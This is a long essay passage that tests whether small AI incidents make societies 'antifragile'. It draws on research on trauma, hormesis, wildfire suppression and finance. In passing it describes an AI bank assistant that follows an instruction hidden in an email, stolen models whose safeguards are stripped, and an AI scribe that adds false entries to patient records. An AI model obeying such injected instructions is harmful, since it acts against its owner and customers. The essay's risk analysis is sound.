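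Other research asks people whether a trauma made them grow. In many such surveys, more than half say it did in at least one area of life. *Growth following adversity is rare* (Bonner, Hankin and colleagues, 2025) summarises studies that give reason to doubt these answers. In 2009 Patricia Frazier and colleagues measured college students twice, two months apart, before and after a traumatic event. The growth students reported was unrelated to the change in their scores. Between 5 and 25 per cent improved reliably, depending on the quality measured. A 2022 study of adults by Frank Infurna and colleagues found lasting growth in 11 per cent.

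Bonner and colleagues followed 682 American children and adolescents for three years. Interviewers asked about stress in sixteen areas of life, and raters who did not know the children scored its severity. The children and their parents separately rated the children's emotional stability and "effortful control", which includes concentrating and sticking to plans. Adversity at the start had no significant relationship with later change in either quality. Children who faced increasing adversity tended to improve less, although the link with parents' ratings of emotional stability could have been due to chance.

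By their own ratings, 48 per cent of the children with little adversity improved in effortful control, compared with 40 per cent of those with substantial adversity at the start and 19 per cent of those whose adversity increased. The difference between the first two groups could be chance. Parents saw a smaller gap between the first and last groups, rating 49 per cent and 38 per cent as improved. Bonner and colleagues conclude that the children who improved after hardship did so despite it, and that people notice these children and credit the hardship.

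These results count against the idea that serious adversity usually builds character, but they do not rule out Seery's finding. A hump-shaped curve can produce a correlation near zero, because the rising and falling halves cancel out. The comparison group also included children with normal levels of stress, so the study did not compare a little stress with none. Bonner and colleagues think challenges may help when people choose, expect and can control them, but few AI incidents meet those conditions.

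Research on antifragility in people remains thin. For their scoping review, *Antifragility and Growth Through Adversity* (2026), Holton, Wright and colleagues found 18 studies of human systems across psychology, health, coaching and leadership, and set aside 29 on other systems, including robotics, logistics and AI. A scoping review maps a body of research without pooling the results to estimate an effect. They are enthusiastic about the concept but report that empirical studies are scarce, and they call for better measures, longer studies and models of the dose. Holton and Wright founded the Antifragile Academy, a business that has worked with athletes on performance, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

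### What an institution would need

The biological cases suggest that an organism gains from a stress when it already has a repair mechanism, the dose is within the helpful range, it has time to recover, and the same repairs can deal with a later stressor. Each of these four conditions has a rough counterpart in institutions.

Organisms evolved repair mechanisms over a very long time. Bacteria, for example, make proteins that bind iron and copper, which would otherwise poison them. Institutions have to build their own mechanisms deliberately. A software supplier needs records for tracing faults and a way to withdraw bad updates. A hospital needs someone with the authority to change a procedure after a false entry turns up in a patient's record. *Antifragility Amid the COVID-19 Crisis* (Al-Azri, 2020), an editorial by an emergency physician, similarly argues that health systems gain from crises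 only if people design them to.

A regulator needs the legal power to demand information and enough experienced staff to interpret it. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell says the agency is losing its most senior people and that interns and fellows will replace them. If a new kind of accident occurred now, the agency would have fewer people able to work out its cause.

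The helpful dose depends on the strength of the recipient. Calabrese and Mattson report that high-risk groups show the same hormetic curve as healthy ones, but at lower doses. A five-hour failure of an AI service might prompt a large hospital to write a backup plan but leave a small clinic struggling to treat its patients. A supplier may learn from ten fault reports a week but have no time to investigate ten thousand overnight. A dose can also be too small. If each hospital sees only one odd transcript, perhaps none will report it, and the regulator will then have nothing to act on. Nobody controls the size of an accident, so a society can't search for the best dose as an experimenter can.

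Recovery takes time, and its benefits do not last. A second stress during the repair adds to the damage, and by the time a much later one arrives, the protection has gone. A hospital has to write its backup plan, train people to use it and repeat the training as staff leave. Regulators can be far slower. President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its radiation rules in May 2025, the commission published its proposal in July 2026, and the new rules could take effect early in 2027, more than a year and a half after the order. A software supplier can often repair a fault in days, but if it also replaces its AI model every few months, some of what it learned about the old model's errors will no longer apply.

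Exposure to one stressor can also protect against a different one. Taleb cites research in which bacteria short of glucose or nitrogen became more resistant to hydrogen peroxide. But this protection does not extend to every stressor. *Antifragile Behavior Change Through Digital Health Behavior Change Interventions* gives the example of a student who improves with criticism but cannot focus through a long class. A hospital that has learned to work on paper during an AI failure will be better prepared for a cyberattack that shuts down its computers, because it can use the same backup plan, but it will be no better at spotting a false diagnosis in a transcript. A supplier that can withdraw a faulty update can also withdraw a sabotaged one, but that will not help if thieves copy its model and run it on their own machines.

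## How small failures can protect the whole: selection and the clearing of hazard

An organism that gains from a small dose of stress has to survive it and repair itself, but a group can improve through selection even if none of its members does either. When the worst restaurants in a town close, for example, the average meal gets better although no cook has learned anything. A small failure can also protect a group by using up what would have fueled a larger one, as a mild fire burns the dead wood on a forest floor. Taleb relies on both mechanisms when he argues that societies gain from disorder, and both require conditions that AI incidents often do not meet.

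### How a population improves while its members fail

In selection, the members of a population differ, some fail, and newcomers copy the survivors. Suppose a town has 50 good restaurants and 50 bad ones, and every year 10 per cent of the good ones and 40 per cent of the bad ones close. After one year, 45 good and 30 bad ones remain, so the good share has risen from 50 to 60 per cent. If the owners who fill the gaps copy the survivors at random, the good share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. If the new owners ignore the survivors and half of the restaurants they open are bad, the good share levels off at 80 per cent. If the closures come from floods that strike good and bad restaurants alike, the good share stays at about 50 per cent no matter how many close.

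Taleb concludes that some parts of a system have to be fragile for the whole to be antifragile. He argues, in a passage of *Antifragile* reproduced by the writer Derek Sivers, that if every restaurant were robust enough to last for ever, diners would get nothing better than cafeteria food. Loi and van der Plas (2020), in *A blindspot of AI ethics*, quote his condition that one owner's failure must not affect others.

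Some of Taleb's other examples depend more on learning than on selection. In a 2012 essay that Farnam Street reproduces, he writes that air travel gets safer after every crash because investigators find the cause and eliminate it. People have to change the remaining planes, which are no safer just because they outlasted the one that crashed. Taleb also borrows an argument from Henry Petroski, a historian of engineering, that if the *Titanic* had not sunk, shipbuilders would have kept building larger liners and the next disaster would have been worse. In an extract in Ben Casnocha's *Book Review* of *Antifragile*, Taleb adds that the victims "unarguably saved more lives than were lost". But nobody can count the deaths in a disaster that did not happen, and shipbuilders might have learned the same lesson from a near miss with an iceberg.

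In *Antifragility and Tinkering in Biology (and in Business)*, the biologists Danchin, Binder and Noria (2011) apply antifragility to single cells. They connect it with "tinkering", in which an organism under stress uses an undesigned property. When a stress exceeds what a cell can absorb, faults may build up until the cell fails. But if the cell has enough copies of the affected part, one variant among them may happen to relieve the stress.

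Ageing is one source of variants. At flexible points in a protein, a building block called asparagine often changes form as the protein ages, so molecules that began identical come to differ. Danchin and colleagues hypothesize that a few of the altered molecules may work better in new conditions and so help the whole cell, but they report no experiment in which cells gained this way. Their evidence is firmer for whole populations. Bacteria evolved new enzymes that let them feed on a by-product of nylon manufacture that did not exist until people made it.

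*Multiscale information processing in the immune system* describes how contact with a foreign substance triggers mutations that improve the fit of antibodies. The most effective cells then multiply, and the body keeps a memory of the encounter. The body can survive the failure of millions of cells during this process.

The term "evolutionary antifragility" covers more than selection. *Applied Antifragility in Natural Systems* (Axenie, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the benefit that a system gets from uneven inputs as it interacts with an uncertain environment. In the book's main example, cancer patients differ in their sensitivity to a drug, and the time before the disease progresses depends on that sensitivity. Suppose the time is proportional to the square of sensitivity, and sensitivity averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The average time is then 9 per cent longer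 than if every patient had a sensitivity of exactly 0.4, because the most sensitive patients raise the average. The patients do not compete with or copy one another, so the example applies the variability claim to a group and involves no selection.

According to the same chapter, a long tail of good outcomes implies a convex response, and a long tail of bad outcomes implies a concave one. This inference works in the chapter's example because patients' sensitivity follows a symmetrical bell curve. If a few patients were far more sensitive than the rest, a straight-line response would also produce a long tail of good outcomes.

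The 2023 review by Axenie and colleagues is closer to Taleb's point about fragile parts. It describes how individuals may die while their population becomes fitter, meaning better suited to the conditions that killed them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* points out that animals in a constant 70 degrees Fahrenheit become very good at living at 70 degrees, while animals in a changeable climate become good at coping with change. Each would outcompete the other in its own climate. Dodos did well for thousands of years without predators, then did badly once predators arrived. By the same reasoning, frequent minor AI failures would favour institutions that are good at surviving minor failures, which may or may not help them with a major one.

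### Whether AI has the population that selection needs

Selection works best when a population has many members, they do not all fail together, and newcomers can copy whatever saved the survivors. The companies that build the most capable AI models fit these conditions poorly because there are only a handful of them. If five companies each had a 5 per cent chance per year of a failure serious enough to close them, one would close every four years on average. In that time, the others would have replaced their models several times.

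Selection is also weak against rare disasters. Suppose an industry has equal numbers of careful companies, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that destroys the company, and careless ones, each with a 1 in 100 chance. After ten years, 99 per cent of the careful companies and 90 per cent of the careless ones survive, so the careful share rises only from 50 to 52 per cent. A newcomer who copied a survivor at random would have a 48 per cent chance of copying a careless one.

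Companies usually close because they run out of money, which may have little to do with safety. A developer that skips safety tests may release its model earlier and win customers. If other people bear the losses from its accidents, selection could fill the industry with careless companies.

Far more hospitals, banks and schools use AI than companies build it, so selection among these users could in principle work faster. But they may fail together. Suppose ten hospitals each have a 10 per cent chance per year of a serious AI failure. On average, one fails each year, whether they use ten independent systems or share one. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10 billion if their systems are independent, but 1 in 10 if they share a system that either works everywhere or fails everywhere. When all ten fail, there is no successful hospital to copy.

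Buying from different suppliers may help less than one would expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Errors on test questions are only indirect evidence about accidents, since two models could miss the same question and still fail at different times in use. But these results make it harder to assume that a hospital's second system will catch a false diagnosis that its first has missed.

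Loi and van der Plas worry that AI may reduce variety among the people and organisations that use it. They imagine Alexander Fleming following a system that recommends the research most likely to reach a prestigious journal. He asks a student to tidy the bench and never notices the mould that would have led him to penicillin. Their other cases are also invented, and their main concern is lost discoveries. But they also think that unplanned diversity plays a key role in recovery from rare shocks, and that the danger is greatest if most organisations and some regulators rely on predictions from past data. If every hospital adopts the staffing plan that an AI system rates most efficient, none may keep the spare nurses who could manage without the system.

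Useful traits spread less reliably among institutions than among cells. A bacterium's descendants inherit whatever allowed it to survive. A hospital might get through an AI failure because one ward had kept its paper charts, but its managers might not realise that this was why they did better than the hospital across town, and the managers there may not even hear that it did better.

A society as a whole has no population of rivals that could replace it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that Taleb admires groups of city-states partly because some die and the rest evolve. But if a modern country collapsed, its residents would get little comfort from seeing other countries improve. Selection can still improve the institutions inside a country, as it improves the cells inside a body, as long as their failures don't destroy the country. Governments can also copy one another's rules without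 waiting for a country to collapse. However, if hospitals in many countries use the same few AI models, they may still fail together even if national laws differ.

### Attackers are selected too

Selection also strengthens the criminals and spies who use AI against institutions. Danchin and colleagues count drug resistance as a case of antifragility. Tumour cells become resistant to anticancer drugs within months, and bacteria to an antibiotic soon after doctors start using it. The tumour benefits from the treatment while the patient suffers. Axenie and colleagues explain in their 2023 review that continuous doses of a drug select for resistant cells and make later treatment ineffective.

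Fraudsters meet the conditions for selection better than AI developers do. There are many of them, they lose little when an attempt fails, one fraudster's arrest need not affect the others, and a successful trick is easy to copy. Suppose a bank blocks nine out of ten AI-written scam messages. The fraudsters can see which one got through and write the next thousand like it. After a series of minor attacks, the bank is safer only if its defences have improved faster than the scams.

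In response to resistance, some oncologists have stopped trying to kill every tumour cell. In adaptive therapy, they adjust the dose as the tumour changes, so that sensitive cells survive and compete with resistant ones. Axenie and colleagues relate this to antifragility because the dose varies more than under standard treatment. The method depends on competition between the cells, so sparing unskilled fraudsters would help the police only if they took victims away from skilled ones.

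### What small fires do for a forest

Wildfire is the usual example of a small event that prevents a large one. If firefighters put out every fire they can, dead wood and undergrowth accumulate until a fire starts that nobody can put out. Ecologists call this the fire suppression paradox. *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) separates this paradox from another effect, which it names the suppression bias. Firefighters can put out mild fires but not the fiercest, so the fires that still burn are the worst of those that started.

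To isolate the bias, they simulated fires with identical weather, fuel and terrain under five firefighting policies. Under the "maximum" policy, crews reached each fire within an hour and put out mild fires most easily. Under two weaker versions, crews arrived after two or four hours. Under the "progressive" policy, crews made no initial attack and later concentrated on the more intense fires. Under the fifth policy, no one fought the fires. Each run used 1,000 ignitions, and the team did 40 runs for each combination of policy and 25 levels of dryness, for a total of 5 million fires. They then did the same for 25 levels of fuel.

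Under maximum suppression, the share of each fire that burned at high severity was more than twice as large as with no suppression. Average severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 3, as much as 102 years of drying under climate change would have added. The largest 1 per cent of fires accounted for 91 per cent of the burned area, compared with 4 per cent when nobody fought the fires. In American records the figure is 98 per cent. Burned area also grew faster as conditions worsened:

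| Years for burned area to double | No suppression | Maximum suppression | Progressive suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the climate dries the fuel | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| As fuel accumulates | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Each simulated fire burned as if no earlier fire had happened, so these results do not test whether a small fire removes the fuel for a large one. Kreider and colleagues treat fuel build-up as well known from other research, and think including it would probably make suppression look worse. The effect they measured is closer to selection, and they compare it to the overuse of antibiotics.

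Total damage can fall even when the average fire becomes more severe. In the simulations, suppression still reduced the area burned. Suppose unsuppressed fires burn 1,000 hectares, 20 per cent of them severely, while suppressed fires burn 300 hectares, 45 per cent of them severely. Suppression would then reduce the severely burned area from 200 hectares to 135. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong active suppression reduced the burned area by up to about 89 per cent, while opportunistic firefighting reduced it by only 9 to 11 per cent.

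Similarly, if a country prevents most minor AI incidents, the remaining incidents will be worse on average, but that alone is not a reason to allow the minor ones.

Instead of letting accidental fires burn, forest managers can choose a suitable day and light a fire themselves. Kreider and colleagues recommend such fires alongside progressive suppression, though they admit that progressive suppression is not always safe or practical, especially near houses.

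### From forests to banks and governments

In 2011 Taleb and the political economist Mark Blyth extended the argument to finance and politics in *The Black Swan of Cairo*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that when governments suppress ups and downs, a system looks calm while hidden risks accumulate, and the longer the calm lasts, the worse the collapse will be. Their main cases were the financial crisis of 2007–8 and the Arab uprisings. Farnam Street's *Suppressing Volatility* highlights their sand pile analogy, in which someone adds sand until the pile collapses and onlookers blame the last grain. According to Taleb and Blyth, commentators made the same mistake when they blamed the riots in Tunisia and Egypt on rising commodity prices instead of on the dictatorships.

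The article combines two mechanisms that need different remedies. The sand pile collapses because sand has accumulated, so someone has to remove some. Taleb and Blyth also imagine a man who spends ten years in a sterile room and then rides a crowded subway, which they expect would soon kill him. Nothing has accumulated in him, but he lacks resistance to germs and needs gradual exposure. Taleb combines the two mechanisms again in The Global Observatory's *Risk and Robustness* (2014), an interview in which he moves from forest fires to stock-market crashes to sterile workplaces.

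The argument that hazard builds up is strongest in finance, where economists can measure the buildup. The Lowy Institute notes that the economist Hyman Minsky wrote about the "instability of stability" decades before Taleb. In Minsky's account, years without defaults lead banks to lend more and their customers to borrow more, until a modest setback ruins many of them at once. A bankruptcy can remove some of this debt. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Taleb thinks that government rescues prevent ordinary business failures only until the government runs out of money and everything fails together. Law & Liberty's *Making Financial Regulation AntiFragile* concludes that regulators should rethink how they try to prevent bank failures and pay more attention to how the financial system copes with them.

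A bank failure can also spread. When a bank cannot pay its debts, its lenders lose money and may fail in turn. In a passage that Taylor Pearson reproduces, Taleb himself says that every plane crash makes the next one less likely, while every bank crash makes the next one more likely. Letting a bank fail therefore removes risk only if its losses do not reach too many others.

What accumulates in politics is much harder to identify. If it is anger, a riot might relieve it or create more of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* reports that Taleb sees the small wars of earlier centuries as "controlled burns" and the alliances that prevented them as a source of larger wars. But small wars can also make a large one more likely. The Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 enlarged Serbia and alarmed Austria-Hungary, and the First World War began less than a year after they ended.

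Taleb and Treverton (2015), in *The Calm Before the Storm*, turned the argument into a forecasting rule, claiming that the best sign of a country's prospects is recent moderate volatility, not a long record of stability. Ukraine fits this rule poorly. It went through the Soviet collapse, a revolution in 2004 and several changes of government before its president fell and war began in 2014. Taleb had also contrasted turbulent Lebanon with orderly Syria. Syria's civil war seemed to prove him right, but Lebanon's economy later collapsed.

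Some calm countries stay calm. Taleb praises Switzerland for its stability and attributes it to the small size of its cantons. He may be right, but the theory needs a way to distinguish Swiss calm from Syrian calm in advance. Otherwise any collapse after a quiet period will seem to confirm the theory, while continued calm will not count against it because the collapse could still come.

### What an AI incident uses up

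To apply the wildfire argument to AI, we have to identify the accumulated hazard that would feed a larger incident. We can then compare how much of it a small incident removes with how much builds up again in the meantime.

Software flaws are the clearest case. Suppose an AI product contains 100 flaws that an attacker could use, and minor attacks lead its supplier to fix 20 a year. If new versions add 10 flaws a year, the product will have 50 left after five years. If they add 30 a year, it will have 150, and the attacks will only have slowed the increase in flaws.

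A fire burns up its own fuel, but an attack on software leaves the flaw in place until engineers repair it and customers install the repair. Unlike most other lessons, a repair lasts without anyone having to remember it. A hospital's backup plan becomes less useful as trained staff leave, while faulty code that has been deleted stays deleted unless somebody puts it back.

Five kinds of AI incident differ in what they do to the stock:

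| Small incident | What could feed a larger one | What happens to the stock |
|---|---|---|
| A thief exploits a flaw in a bank's AI assistant | The same flaw at other banks | Falls as the banks install the repair |
| An AI scribe adds a false entry to a patient's record | False entries in other patients' records | Falls only if staff search the old records |
| AI trading programs cause a brief fall in share prices | Shares that investors bought with borrowed money | Falls as investors sell and repay their loans |
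| A thief copies an AI model | Copies outside the developer's control | Rises |
| An AI model helps an amateur to make a small amount of poison | The abilities of AI models | Stays the same |

The bank may fix one flaw without fixing the weakness that caused it. If a thief hid an instruction in an email and the assistant followed it, engineers can block that wording. But another thief can phrase the instruction differently, and the attack may work again as long as the model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from other text.

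When an AI scribe puts a false entry in a medical record, the error does not by itself reduce the hazard. Correcting it leaves every other false entry in place, and the scribe may add more the same afternoon. If the error leads the hospital to search all its transcripts, the number of false entries could fall a great deal, but a random check of a hundred transcripts might have led to the same search.

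The fall in share prices most resembles a forest fire, because the event itself burns off the fuel, which in this case is debt. Investors who have borrowed too much have to sell, and they then have less debt when the next fall comes. As with bank failures, the benefit depends on the damage being contained. If their sales push prices down further, other investors will have to sell as well, and the small fall may become a crash.

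When a thief copies a model, the stock of hazard grows. The developer can close the route the thief used, which makes the next theft harder, but it cannot recall the copy. The thief can make more copies, remove the model's safeguards and pass it on to people who could not have stolen it themselves.

AI models become more capable because developers use more computing power and better methods. After a small incident, the police may catch the amateur and seize his poison, and the developer may train its model to refuse similar requests. Those measures make misuse harder, but the model still has the knowledge, and the next one will probably have more. Ten years of minor incidents would therefore not reduce the models' dangerous abilities the way ten years of small fires reduce the dead wood in a forest. Those abilities would decline only if people withdrew the models or removed the abilities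 from them.

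## Whether the concept is coherent

Oil options, muscles, restaurants and forests can all gain from disorder, but for different reasons. An option caps its owner's loss, a muscle repairs itself, a town loses its worst restaurants, and a mild fire burns dead wood. Scott Alexander wonders in the *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten whether options, evolution and exercise have anything in common, or whether each is antifragile in its own way. They share a pattern in their results but no common cause, so evidence that muscles gain from strain isn't evidence that government ministries do. Some critics argue that the word "antifragile" is misleading even as a description of results.

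### The put option and the person on the other side

Kovalenko and Sornette (2012), in *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems*, conclude that antifragility does not exist. In their view, people use the word for systems designed to benefit from a particular stressor that hurts others, and those systems remain vulnerable to stressors outside the design.

Their main example is the put option, a contract that gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price. Suppose a share costs $100, and an investor pays a bank $5 for the right to sell it at $100 in a year. If the share falls to $60, she can buy one at that price and sell it to the bank for $100, for a profit of $35 after the $5 fee. If it rises, she ignores the contract and loses the $5. When the share is equally likely to end at $90 or $110, she breaks even on average. When it is equally likely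 to end at $60 or $140, she makes $15 on average, so she gains from variability. But the bank loses $15 on average, so together they gain nothing.

The strategy also works best when few people use it. In the 1980s large American investors wanted this kind of protection for their whole portfolios, but according to Kovalenko and Sornette, banks could not or would not sell that many options at an acceptable price. The economists Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein devised a substitute called portfolio insurance. An investor could get almost the same result as from a put option by following a formula for selling shares and buying bonds as share prices fell.

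Suppose the formula requires a fund to sell $2 million of shares whenever the market falls by 1 per cent. One fund's sales make little difference to the market, but if 1,000 funds follow the same formula, they will sell $2 billion of shares. If those sales push prices down by another 1 per cent, the funds will have to sell another $2 billion. Kovalenko and Sornette report that more than a third of American institutional investors were using portfolio insurance by October 1987. When prices began to slip, the formulas required sales that drove prices lower. On 19 October American shares lost more than a fifth of their value. Portfolio insurance had protected its users against falling prices only as long as somebody was willing to buy their shares, and many economists later concluded that it had made the crash much worse.

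In 2008 the banks' protection nearly failed because its largest seller could not pay. Banks had bought securities built from American mortgages and insured them with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a security loses value or defaults. The largest seller of these swaps was AIG, then the world's largest insurance company. When the housing market fell, AIG owed more on them than it could pay. The American government rescued it on 16 September, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Kovalenko and Sornette add that the rescue let major banks collect in full most of what AIG owed them, at the taxpayers' expense. Without it, the banks would have lost much of their protection in the crisis for which they had bought it.

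Taleb's formal work already allows for much of this. In *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, he and Douady measure fragility against a given source of stress, and they warn that a system built to withstand stress up to a certain level may collapse beyond it. Taleb and West limit antifragility to one variable and one range. Taleb's definition, as quoted in *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, includes the words "for some range of variation", so these limits are not a retreat under criticism. Kovalenko and Sornette accept the narrow claim, writing that some strategies "on average, benefit from variability, but not any variability". They disagree with Taleb mainly about whether such a limited property deserves a grand name.

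The point about the other side of the contract applies more to finance than to biology, because one person's muscles can grow without anyone else's shrinking. For muscles, Kovalenko and Sornette argue instead that bodies evolved under constant load, and astronauts lose bone and muscle without it, so it is "almost a tautology" that bodies need stress. This explains why muscles gain from exercise rather than refuting that they do. But it weakens the comparison with institutions, which have not spent millions of years adapting to AI failures.

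Two parts of the critique still hold. A system that puts its resources into preparing for one stressor has fewer left for the others, so a hospital that spends its training days on AI failures may be less ready for a fire. And a society cannot gain from a transfer between its own members. If a security company earns more after every AI-assisted attack, its position is like the investor's put option, but its customers bear the losses, so its profit is not a gain for the country as a whole.

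### What remains of "an antifragile society"

Under Taleb's restrictions, calling a society antifragile is incomplete without specifying what kind of harm it gains from and within what range. A complete claim might be that, over five years, a country's hospitals postpone fewer operations if their AI services' failures vary in length between one and four hours than if every failure lasts two and a half hours. This could be true and useful, but it wouldn't apply to a nine-hour failure, a stolen AI model or false entries in medical records.

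Collecting many such statements would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to weigh hospitals' gains against, say, courts' losses.

Someone could instead choose a single broad variable, such as all the harm that AI does in a country over ten years, and a range that includes every incident that might happen. To be antifragile in this sense, a society would have to gain on average from uneven incidents and also survive the worst of them. This would be an important claim, but nobody has measured how a society responds to the worst incidents, and Kovalenko and Sornette's objection applies fully because the range no longer excludes any stressor. People who call a society antifragile usually want the reassurance of this broad claim, but at best they have evidence for a few narrow ones.

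### What "resilience" already covers

Another objection is that the concept of resilience already covers anything true in antifragility. In 1996 the ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is how quickly a system returns to its previous state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how much disturbance a system can take before it flips into a different state, as when a clear lake turns murky and stays that way. Kovalenko and Sornette add a level at which the system adapts its parts, or even transforms itself, to cope.

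More recent definitions of resilience also include adaptation. *Resilience* (2026) defines resilience as the capacity to maintain functionality when facing change, and divides it into robustness, which depends on a system's structure, and adaptivity, which depends on its ability to change. *Modeling social resilience* (2023) uses the same division for social organisations and stresses that resilience means more than preserving the status quo. *Resilience* warns that more adaptivity is not always better, because a system that is already robust and adaptive may keep reorganising itself until it becomes less robust.

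Kovalenko and Sornette conclude that antifragility does not exist, but their own measure of resilience allows for the growth claim. They describe the response to a shock with four numbers: the share of capacity left at the lowest point (λ), the time taken to reach that point (τ₁), the share of the original capacity that the system finally recovers (Λ), and the time the recovery takes (τ₂). They note that Λ can be greater than 1, in which case the shock has had a lasting benefit.

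Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a day. After a cyberattack, that number falls steadily to 60 over two days, then climbs steadily to 105 over the next thirty. Λ is 1.05, so the hospital has grown stronger. But by the end of the recovery it has treated about 565 fewer patients than it would have without the attack, and it needs another 113 days at the higher level to make up the difference. If a second attack comes before then, the hospital may never catch up. A Λ above 1 therefore does not show that the hospital benefited from the attack.

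Some writers still defend antifragility as a separate idea. In *The Concept of Antifragility and its Implications*, Aven (2015) argues that it improves risk analysis by drawing attention to how risk and performance change over time, and to how high performance later requires some variation and risk now. For example, an analyst who only checks whether a power station meets today's standard might never ask whether its operators are learning. This is good advice for risk analysts, but much of it would be familiar to researchers who already treat adaptivity as half of resilience.

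Curci and Chiffi (2024), in *Fragility and Antifragility in Cities and Regions*, try to distinguish antifragility from resilience more precisely. They call a system resilient in the restricted sense if it recovers its old functions after a shock, and resilient in the extended sense if it performs those functions better than before. They argue that only an antifragile system acquires new functions. Suppose a flood destroys a town's bridge. Rebuilding the bridge as it was shows restricted resilience, and building a wider one shows extended resilience. If the town also turns the ruined riverbank into a park that can hold floodwater, it has acquired a new function and may be antifragile.

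This distinction is clear enough for bridges, but it excludes Taleb's favourite example, the muscle, because a muscle that can lift more weight has no new function. The distinction also depends on how one describes the function. If a hospital learns to work on paper during an AI failure, one observer may say it has gained the ability to work without computers, and another that it is treating patients as it always did. Curci and Chiffi do not claim to be interpreting Taleb, and they differ from him on a basic point. They call an object fragile without specifying a hazard, and reserve "vulnerability" for cases where the hazard is specified, such as the share of a city's buildings that would collapse in a wind of 160 kilometres an hour. For Taleb and Douady, a house's fragility depends on the source of stress being considered.

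Engineers who protect power stations, waterworks and similar infrastructure offer a more practical defence. *Beyond Resilience* (2026) gives a good reason to distinguish recovery from improvement. A plant may keep running after a cyberattack through manual overrides, temporary workarounds and exhausted operators, and appear to have coped well, while still having the same weaknesses as before. The paper calls for an explicit mechanism that turns disruption into a durable gain. Jin and Lee are similarly strict about AI. They treat robustness and resilience as foundations for antifragility, and say that patching a system after each failure is only part of it.

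Asking for a mechanism is useful whether or not the result is called antifragility. A government that claims to have learned from an AI incident should be able to name the procedure it changed and the future harm that the change will reduce. The claim that a system can grow stronger after shocks needs no new word, because the broader definitions of resilience already allow for it. "Antifragile" adds a claim that those definitions do not include, that a system does better when shocks vary more around the same average size. People who hope that small AI incidents will strengthen society seldom make this second claim.

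### Which thing is supposed to gain

In *What is fragile?*, the economist Arnold Kling complains that people need a better definition of fragility than "I'll know it when Nassim Taleb sees it". He asks whether the word applies to a person, a choice, a process or a system. This matters because one event can have opposite effects at different levels. If an AI scribe's error injures a patient, the hospital may lose a lawsuit but improve its checks, and the supplier may fix the scribe for every other hospital. Someone who wants to call the episode a success can do so by considering only the levels that improved.

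Taleb answers part of this objection by saying that the parts of a system may have to be fragile for the whole to gain, so he does not contradict himself when he calls a restaurant fragile and the restaurant trade antifragile. But the label is ambiguous when readers have to guess which unit or outcome it refers to. Alexander finds an entry in *Antifragile* that lists Spartan foot soldiers as antifragile and bloggers as fragile. The soldiers were good at war, but they needed flat ground and an unbroken line. Alexander's own blog gained readers during the protests and the pandemic of the preceding years. A blogger's audience may grow in a crisis while his reputation suffers, so whether he counts as antifragile depends on which outcome one measures.

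Kling also doubts that "be antifragile" gives any practical guidance, because most political disagreements can be restated as disagreements about where fragility lies. He suggests that conservatives see long-established habits as antifragile, while a progressive could answer that those habits make a society fragile when conditions change. Similarly, one person may say that strict AI licensing would make a country fragile by leaving it dependent on a few approved companies. Another may say that letting anyone download powerful models would make it fragile because nobody could recall a dangerous one. Both want an antifragile country, but the concept doesn't help them choose between their policies.

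Kling quotes a more useful rule from Alexander. It is better to reduce variation where catastrophes are frequent and fall on people who did not choose the risk, and to increase it where people are free to choose and can recognise a good option, since everyone can then adopt the best result. By this rule, a country should welcome a wide variety of AI scribes if hospitals can compare them and drop the bad ones, but not a wide variety of security practices among companies whose stolen models could harm people who never used them.

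### Labels applied after the event

In *Creative Resilience*, a review of *Antifragile* for *Nature*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2012) accused Taleb of hindsight and confirmation bias. Taleb argues that size makes companies and animals fragile, and mentions mammoths and failed corporate mergers. Shermer replied that it is easy to pick large things that failed. He wrote that boa constrictors and many large mammals were doing well, as were Apple and Google. He also complained that the book has no checklist of what companies or countries can do to prepare for rare disasters.

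Taleb replied that Shermer had overlooked some fifty rules of thumb in the book, and that antifragility is a mathematical idea. Shermer was mostly objecting to Taleb's claims about which things have the curves that the mathematics describes. The survival of boa constrictors cannot refute a theorem about those curves. But an example of something large that thrives is evidence against the claim that size makes things fragile, even if it doesn't affect the definition of fragility.

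Taleb's comparison of Lebanon and Syria has the same weakness. In a passage that the *Book Review* quotes, he writes that the two had similar wealth per person about a century ago, but that by 2012 Lebanon's standard of living was three to six times as high as Syria's. He attributes the gap to the Baath Party's centralised modernisation of Syria. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two countries, and it measures wealth even though Lebanon had been through a civil war that Taleb says decimated its population. Counting deaths up to 1990 would have made Lebanon look like the fragile one, and looking only at its economy after the later collapse might do the same.

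A person can avoid this problem by stating the unit, stressor, range, outcome and date before the results come in. For example, a health ministry could publish this prediction at the end of 2026: "In this country, hospitals whose AI supplier has three or more failures of one to four hours in 2027 will postpone at least 20 per cent fewer operations per hour of failure in 2028 than similar hospitals whose supplier has none in 2027." Suppliers' faults would largely determine which hospitals had the failures, so the comparison would be less likely to reflect differences in how well the hospitals were run. If both groups had failures in 2028 and the first group did no better, the prediction would be wrong.

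Even a correct prediction would support only the growth claim. To find out whether the hospitals gained overall, the ministry would have to subtract the operations they postponed in 2027. To test the variability claim, it would need to compare hospitals with the same number and total length of failures, but with the hours spread differently.

No result could count against the claim that "a society that tolerates small AI failures will be stronger in the long run". If the society avoids disaster, a defender of the claim can say that its small failures taught it enough. If a disaster comes, the defender can say that the society had too few small failures, or the wrong kind, or that the long run has not yet arrived.

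### The price of gaining from disorder

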